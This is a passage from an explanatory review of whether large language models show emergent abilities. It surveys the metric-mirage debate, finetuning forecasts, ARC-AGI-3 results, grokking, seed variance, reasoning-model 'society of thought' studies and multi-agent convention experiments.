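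Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim large models cannot have emergent abilities.

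### Replies to the objection

Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. One reply is that success on the whole task is often what matters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that many measures of practical or political interest are all-or-nothing. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and a government worried about malware wants to know whether a model can write any that works.

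This is a good reason to keep measuring whole-task success, but it doesn't make that success unpredictable. If accuracy per token improves steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate it and use the formula to calculate when perfect answers will become common.

Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2022 and found this on three BIG-Bench tasks, which they rescored with metrics that give partial credit for imperfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are also far from linear. In their simulations, both scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it counts matching runs of up to four words. The 2022 rescoring therefore doesn't settle whether the jumps came from the choice of metric.

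A less noticed result in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, and found that it improved steadily even while the scores stayed near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks among them, however, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together in the smaller models and separated only around the scale where the scores rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the shared movement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. If they are right, the early improvement in loss on these tasks was not progress in telling right answers from wrong ones, and it supports the mirage explanation less than it seems to.

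### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues tested the objection by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and with the same basic design. They compared scores on 12 benchmarks with each model's pretraining loss (its average loss on its training text) rather than with its size. They tested the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens during training. This gave a much denser curve than the 2022 plots.

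Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and only then improved. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then changed the metric on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only toward 0.75, the value that a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

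(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can thus improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This casts some doubt on the LaMDA test by Schaeffer and colleagues, since Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities. The smooth Brier curves may partly reflect models guessing more cautiously as they grew, before they could do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument holds only if accuracy on the task itself improves steadily. Scaling laws establish steady improvement only for average loss over all text, and Du and colleagues stress that this can differ from improvement on a task. On MMLU, average loss kept falling while the models learned nothing measurable about which option was correct.

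A threshold in loss also explains why earlier researchers saw thresholds in size. If loss falls with the number of parameters toward a minimum *L*∞, and an ability appears when loss drops below *η*, then:

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

The ability appears when N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here *N*₀ and *α* are positive constants, and the amount of training text stays the same. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss, so the size threshold falls.

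Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat and then climbed gradually. This supports the idea that some abilities have a starting point, but gives little support to the idea that they arrive all at once. The check with continuous metrics covered only the two multiple-choice exams, so it remains open whether the pattern on GSM8K depends on the metric. Another lab could not use the loss threshold of 2.2 as a warning level, because it applies only to Du and colleagues' training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and losses on different texts are not directly comparable.

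### Forecasting a jump by finetuning

A curve that looks smooth once all the results are in may still have been impossible to forecast from its flat part. Snell and colleagues tested whether researchers who have only models that perform at chance on a task can predict when better models will start to succeed.

Their method uses finetuning, which means further training on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that only see a few examples in a prompt. More finetuning examples move the starting point further. Snell and colleagues describe each curve as a flat line followed by a straight slope:

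score = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

*B* is the score at chance, *A* is the steepness of the slope, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. They then describe how *E* changes with the number of finetuning examples, *D*:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Researchers finetune weak models on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and extend it down to the handful of examples in a prompt. They use the extended curve to predict when models will begin to succeed without finetuning.

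Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters. They checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models actually began to improve. They also held back their better small models to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Greatest increase in compute over which the forecast worked |
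|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9-fold |

Forecasts are therefore possible even while scores are flat, but only over a short range. Even a forecast reaching 4.3-fold ahead would not have covered the 14-fold step from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion-parameter version. Snell and colleagues contrast this short range with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached about 1,000-fold ahead on tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve.

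The results may also make the method look better than it is. Larger models were known to succeed on all four benchmarks, so the test could not show how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, using APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The researchers predicted that a version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no such model to test.

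They also confirmed that some jumps remain under a continuous metric. In their models, the probability of the correct answer was still flat at first on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Du and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU with models from a different developer. It is unclear why finetuning moves the point where improvement begins. It might speed up a change inside the network or reveal an ability that was already there.

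Later work has not ended the disagreement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves continuously under a finer one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models and likens them to the jumps in large ones. This is a reason to look for similar changes in large models, but weak evidence that they occur, because the models differ so much in size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested because of the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues.

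### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the organization ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and called it "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

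That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The score also varied with the amount of reasoning allowed, but did not rise steadily with it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum.

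OpenAI had reported a similar effect before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which compared runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without retained reasoning and condensed histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later saw a large gain from similar settings in its own tests of Astra. It now plans to report results from both harnesses.

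A model's score on this test can therefore rise sharply without any change in the model, so a low score in March was poor evidence of what models could do with better software around them. Such software does not account for the rise to 62.7%, however, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions.

The rise was hard to foresee, even for ARC Prize. Before releasing the test, its staff thought that AI models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model generally plays a game about as efficiently as a person once it understands the mechanics. If so, understanding the rules is a threshold within each game, and scores could rise quickly once models begin to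 cross it.

### Steady growth on an index

The Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research organization Epoch AI, showed no such leap. It combines results from 41 benchmarks and gives more weight to better scores on harder ones. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

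The method that Epoch AI publishes shows how both patterns can occur together. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability belongs to the model and is its index value. Difficulty and slope belong to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slope:

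| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At 14 to 16 points a year, going from 20% to 80% would take less than a year on ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, and more than two years on WeirdML.

The formula also explains why scores seem to stay flat before they rise. On any one benchmark, each additional index point multiplies the odds, score ÷ (1 − score), by the same amount. On ARC-AGI, a gain of about 3.3 points doubles the odds. That gain takes a model from 0.5% to 1%, which is easy to miss, or from 33% to 50%, which is a much larger change in the score. Steady growth in the odds therefore looks abrupt when plotted as a percentage, much as steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks abrupt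 when only perfect answers count.

But steady growth with an ordinary slope does not account for the leap on ARC-AGI-3. In the six months from March to September, the index would have grown by 7 or 8 points. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, that growth would have raised the best score from 0.5% to between 2% and 3%. Reaching 62.7% would require a slope three and a half to four times as steep.

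Such a slope is possible, particularly if success depends on grasping a game's rules. Models may also have improved faster at this kind of task than at others. The index gives each model a single number for capability, so that kind of improvement would appear only as an unusually good result on one benchmark. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models can be very capable in their field and still get a low index value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind the index, presents it as a way to detect rapid accelerations in capability. The steady index is therefore evidence against a sudden general gain, but it is compatible with a sudden gain on a few tests.

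A forecaster in March 2026 could not have used the formula to predict September's score with any confidence. When every model scores near zero, the benchmark could be slightly too hard with a steep slope or far too hard with a shallow one, and the results fit both equally well. Forecasters can't tell which is true until scores begin to rise. Snell and colleagues tried to get around this same problem by finetuning, and it exists even if capability grows perfectly steadily.

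The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the index compare successive releases, not different sizes of one model. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from two companies and may differ in training data and methods as well as scale. Their scores therefore cannot establish an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues define it. To test for one, a developer would have to train several models of closely spaced sizes in the same way and run each on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness.

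## Where an apparently new ability comes from

Even closely spaced benchmark scores would not show what changed in a model when it began to succeed. The model may have learned a general method, or it may only have become better at using the prompt. Its developers may have had a lucky training run, or its training text may have already contained the skill. Researchers can tell these causes apart by controlling the training, searching the data or examining the network's internals. Most such experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

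### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but succeeds on new ones only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network used in LLMs) on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For division modulo 97, they trained the network on half the entries in the table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, which gave no indication that, for example, 5 comes after 4.

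The model got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it needed almost a million to do as well on the other entries and showed little sign of progress on them before step 100,000. The improvement came very late, but it may have been less sudden than "jump" suggests, since it could have taken several hundred thousand steps.

Scarce data lengthened the delay. On a related task, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data added 40–50% to the typical training time. With plentiful data, accuracy on new examples and on training examples rose more or less together.

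Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency *k*, with *w* = 2π*k*/113, it uses a formula from school trigonometry:

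cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A network that used a single frequency would be prone to mistakes. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network combines five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would total 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would total about 1.4. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

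They could then measure how much of this circuit existed at each point in training. One measure was the network's error when it could use only the five frequencies. Another was its error on the training examples when it could not use them, which shows how much it still relied on memorized answers.

| Phase | Passes through the training data | Error on new pairs | Error using only the five frequencies | Training error without them |
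|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

So the network had built most of the circuit before its test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. The circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than the memorized answers need, so weight decay favors the circuit and eventually removes the memorized answers. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise explains grokking on this task in terms of two families of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes.

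Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about metrics does not apply here, because the loss on new pairs also drops suddenly, and loss is a continuous metric. Only a measurement of the circuit shows the gradual progress. But Nanda and colleagues could define that measurement only after they knew the finished circuit, and they could not predict when the drop would come.

It is also unclear how far the explanation extends. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that learned modular addition from pictures. But in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, which suggests that it depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*,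 Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no network in which a circuit could form. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a model has formed a circuit like Nanda and colleagues'.

### Luck in training

Grokking concerns one network over time, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Such comparisons usually use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers repeat each run many times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

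Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of runs in the high cluster rose gradually, and so did the average score, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

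Suppose, for example, that 40% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%. But a developer who trains a single model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump from 5% to 90%, and a 16% chance of seeing a drop from 90% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues found similar variety in real runs, where some seeds gave a sharp jump and others a nearly straight line.

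An average over seeds can therefore hide jumps that individual runs make. It can also create a pattern that successful runs don't follow. On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising with width, and the average dipped only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

In another experiment, the average itself jumped. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: the correct rule of English and a shortcut based on word order. Once 10% of certain other training sentences favored the correct rule, average accuracy over 80 seeds rose from almost zero to 80%. Some seeds scored 80–100%, while others still followed the shortcut and scored zero, so the high average did not mean that every network had become fairly good at grammar. Some kept following the shortcut even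 when all of those other sentences favored the correct rule.

Zhao and colleagues still found evidence of a threshold. Networks below a certain size never succeeded, and the two clusters appeared abruptly once networks had enough layers. The clusters appeared at a smaller size than the one where most runs began to succeed, so a single run at each size can easily overestimate the threshold. They also remained under continuous metrics, which is evidence against the view that better metrics always remove a jump.

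Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's scores over 80 random seeds formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. The larger model always scored about 25% or more. The loss on the general training data showed no such split. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal training loss perform about equally well, but that may not hold near a threshold.

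This experiment is a limited substitute for training from scratch, because the models were relearning something the researchers had partly erased. It does not show how much luck affects the largest models, but it casts doubt on any threshold based on a single run per model size, including those in the 2022 plots.

### Better use of the prompt

A Qwen model that scored near zero on MMLU, far below chance, was failing to give valid answers. The two clusters therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned the format of the test. A large model might likewise seem to gain an ability when it has only become better at following the prompt.

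Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed one such explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024). In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. As Krakauer and colleagues summarize the argument, larger models get predictably better at this, and instruction tuning (further training in following instructions) also helps. Together, these improvements would account for the abilities that other researchers call emergent.

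The explanation fits the 2022 results quite well, since Wei and colleagues put solved examples in the prompts and so partly measured how well each model could use them. But learning a task from a few examples is a considerable ability, and the explanation does not account for how larger models become better at it. It also fits some tasks better than others. A few solved sums can show a model what kind of answer to give, but the model still needs a way to add numbers it has not seen together.

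Lu and colleagues tested the explanation by giving models without instruction tuning, in many sizes up to 175 billion parameters, tasks with no solved examples in the prompt. They reported that the emergent abilities largely disappeared. This is good evidence that those abilities depended on the two aids, but weaker evidence that the larger models lacked the underlying skills, because a model with neither aid may fail by not recognizing which task it is meant to do. Snell and colleagues' finetuning results can't settle whether the larger models had those skills, because finetuning might teach a model the task or only the format.

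The 2024 conclusion does not automatically apply to reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so strengthens whatever reasoning led to them. In one experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning started with almost no correct answers on an arithmetic puzzle. After 250 steps of this training, it solved about 58%. Practice on the puzzle explains that gain better than in-context learning does. The result does not refute the 2024 conclusion, however, because researchers trained this ability deliberately, and it did not appear unexpectedly with size. A similar test for reasoning models would need tasks quite unlike those rewarded during training.

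### Checking the training data

The simplest explanation for a surprising ability is that the model learned it from its training text. Nobody checked this before *60 Minutes* claimed in April 2023 that a model knew Bengali without having been trained on it. CBS confirmed to The Daily Beast that the model was PaLM, whose training text included roughly 194 million tokens in the Bengali alphabet.

Google replied with a narrower claim. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, but that it had not trained the model to translate or answer questions. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had similarly said when he presented PaLM in 2022 that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

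This version is much more interesting, and the figure of 194 million tokens does not refute it. A model might learn two languages separately and then connect them. But web text can contain translations, for instance in dictionaries or on bilingual pages, even if nobody included them on purpose. To support Pichai's claim, Google would have to search the data thoroughly for such passages, since a few could be enough for the model to learn the connection.

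The claim was also vague about the ability itself. According to AIwire (2023), the linguist Emily Bender called the claim that the system could translate "all of Bengali" disingenuous and asked how anyone could test it. A useful claim would have specified which kinds of text PaLM could translate, how well, and which related material was missing from its training.

Anyone could find Bangla in the training data by checking a published paper, but the correction spread slowly. Two days after AIwire reported the criticism, Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) repeated the original claim. This kind of check is much harder when a developer doesn't publish what its training data contain, because outsiders then have to rely on the company making the claim.

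### Dialogue inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. Kim and colleagues argue that these passages resemble a conversation among several people, which they call a "society of thought", and that this helps the models reason. If they are right, part of a single model's ability comes from something like the interaction that supporters of multi-agent systems hope for.

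They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models built on the same foundations. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for four behaviors:

- asking a question and answering it
- shifting to another perspective
- conflict between perspectives
- reconciling conflicting views

DeepSeek-R1 was 34 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective, after adjusting for text length. QwQ-32B showed larger differences. DeepSeek-R1 also showed these behaviors more often on harder problems.

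These categories are very broad. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, and trying another approach counts as a shift, so one person checking their own work would do both. Kim and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how many voices each text contained. When they tested it on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, its estimates closely tracked the true number of speakers. This shows that Gemini can distinguish voices in text that has several speakers, but not that a model's reasoning contains more than one voice.

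The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the behavior and then measure the effect. Kim and colleagues took a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into 32,768 features. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. When they added it to the model's activity as it worked on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

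The four dialogue behaviors became more common, but so did checking results and abandoning failed attempts, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that keeps writing "Oh!" may do better because it stops to check its work, whether or not this resembles a conversation. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but only by about 4 points more than randomly chosen features of other kinds. The large gain therefore seems to depend much more on surprise than on conversation in general.

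In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers and the right format, with no reward for dialogue. It nevertheless began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself more often as its accuracy improved. It seldom reconciled the competing ideas. The researchers also gave some models a head start by finetuning them on solutions written as dialogues, and others by finetuning them on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice:

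| Model | Training step | After dialogues | After single-voice solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue helped these small models learn faster, but a Qwen model with no head start eventually caught up, so the dialogues were not necessary for its final accuracy. Speakers in written dialogues also have many chances to correct one another, so either the extra voices or the extra checking could explain the faster learning. Comparing models trained on equally thorough solutions in one voice and in several would separate the two effects.

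For now, "society" is mostly a label, because all the voices come from one model and each has access to everything the others have written. None can contribute information that the rest lack, as a separate agent with its own tools or experience could. Training did not reward the dialogue directly, but LLMs learn from text that is full of arguments and interviews, so reinforcement learning could have strengthened a pattern that was already there.

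Kim and colleagues deliberately take no side on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the study, are less careful in their essay, which states that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. The steering experiment shows that one feature can affect accuracy on one puzzle in an 8-billion-parameter model, but this does not explain why much larger models do better at reasoning in general.

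### Evidence of internal reorganization

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of a new organization inside the network, one that allows a simpler description of the network, before an LLM's ability is called emergent. They complain that nearly all writing on emergent abilities, including the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, leaves this out.

They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when the term applies. The network that learned to add modulo 113 is a useful test case because researchers understand it thoroughly.

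| Condition | What it requires | The modular addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts brings a new organization | Not shown: the change came with more training at a fixed size |
| Criticality | A rapid change brings a new organization | Partly: test loss drops suddenly, but the circuit forms gradually |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation | Yes: five frequencies do the work |
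| Novel bases | The system finds a new "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Yes: sines and cosines replace arbitrary symbols |
| Generalization | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Only to new pairs of numbers |

By this list the network is a good candidate for emergence, although its ability developed gradually internally. But Krakauer and colleagues raise a further difficulty for any system that learns. In physics, complex behavior can come from simple parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out". An LLM takes in huge amounts of structured information and adjusts every parameter to fit it, which they call "knowledge-in". If training has in effect programmed a behavior into the network, they would hardly call it emergent. A claim of emergence becomes weaker the more of the world language already describes.

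Krakauer and colleagues don't rule out emergence in learning systems. They accept one case, an image-recognition network in which Guth and Ménard found that the structure of the learned parameters changed in kind just as performance began to improve. They consider the evidence in language models suggestive but incomplete. For example, OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. A later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less of a simplification than it first appeared. Krakauer and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

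They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many kinds of problems with a few compact ideas. A calculator is very capable but can't adapt its method for square roots to a new purpose. They believe LLMs have at best shown emergent capability. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition, under which a system that solved hard problems by using a lot of resources would not count as intelligent, however many it solved.

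Krakauer and colleagues' standard is sensible for scientific claims, but people who worry about a dangerous ability need to know when a model acquires it, whether or not the network has reorganized itself. For them, "emergent" in Wei and colleagues' sense is still useful. The distinction between training and emergence is also less clear than it sounds. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking birds as an example of knowledge-in emergence, although evolution shaped the birds' behavior. In the addition network, training rewarded correct sums, but nobody specified the circle or the five frequencies.

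The greatest obstacle is the work required to analyze a model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a one-layer network that does a single task, and they warn that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder problems. If there is no evidence of reorganization in a leading LLM, that may only be because nobody has been able to look closely enough.

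## Experiments on whether agents reach agreement without a leader

Interaction between agents is easier to study than interaction inside a network, because researchers can read every message and decide what each agent sees. The simplest experiments test whether agents without a leader settle on a common choice. Two teams found that they do, sometimes in groups of hundreds. A third found that groups of 4 to 16 agents did not reliably agree.

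### The naming game

In the naming game, players have to agree on a name for something, but they meet only in pairs. In the standard theoretical model, each player keeps a list of names. A speaker picks one from their list, and if the listener's list also contains it, both delete all their other names. Otherwise the listener adds it to their own list. No player sees the whole group, yet simulated groups end up sharing a single name, and groups of people have done the same in laboratory experiments.

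Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025), had LLM agents play a version of this game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents simultaneously picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent both players' choices and the points from its last five interactions. It described a game with one partner and never mentioned a larger population, so agents had a reason to match their partner but not to seek a convention for everyone.

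Groups of 24 agents still agreed on one letter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with each of three 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

A version with only two names makes it easier to see how a name spreads. Llama 3.1 agents kept their name after 99.4% of matches and switched to their partner's name after 97.3% of mismatches. Once one name leads by chance, agents using it match more often and keep it, while agents using the other name mostly fail to match and switch. The lead grows until everyone uses the same name.

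This is self-organization in a fairly strong sense, since agents earned points only for agreeing within their pairs. But it is weak evidence of intelligence, because the theoretical model, whose players follow one fixed rule, closely reproduced the rise in the agents' success rate.

### A bias that appeared only in the group

Flint Ashery and colleagues also checked whether the agents preferred some names from the start. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet groups of these agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

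The cause was an asymmetry in how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, the share of agents choosing M had risen to 56%, and M then spread further through the population.

So an agent can pass a bias test on its own and still bias a group. But the bias was at least partly present in the individual agent, and researchers could have found it by giving a single agent an invented history, if they had known which histories mattered.

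The effect also varied by model. Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs and Llama 2 groups in 36, but Claude groups chose M in only 26. Fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the Claude result for this pair of names is weak evidence of group bias.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the fact that the bias depends on an agent's history. With two names and five remembered interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers extracted a model's probability of choosing each name after every history, which let them simulate very large groups without running the model again. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words.

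Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that agents had individually, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. In one reversal, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended toward "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

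### How many holdouts can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention is. They filled every agent's memory with one name and added agents that always used the other. They counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert the whole group:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favored name | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
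| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Similar experiments with people suggest that a group changes its convention once about 25% of its members are committed to an alternative. For LLM agents, the share needed ranged from zero to two thirds, so there seems to be no general tipping point. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the name Q without any committed agents. Claude groups needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction, which fits with there being little evidence that they favored either name.

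### Following the majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) removed the memory and the reward for matching that agents had in the naming game. This is the experiment with up to 1,000 agents described at the start. It first appeared as a preprint in 2024 and came out in *Science Advances* in 2026.

De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half of a group's agents started with one of two meaningless options, labeled "k" and "z", and half started with the other. The program picked one agent at a time at random, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it which option to support. The prompt neither told agents to agree nor showed them their own previous choice. Because models often prefer one label, the program kept swapping the two at random.

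In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within an average of ten updates per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly toward agreement but did not reach it before the runs ended. When De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree, the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to reach agreement.

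To explain these differences, they measured how an agent's choice depends on the size of the majority. They describe the state of a group of *N* agents by a number *m*:

m = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / N

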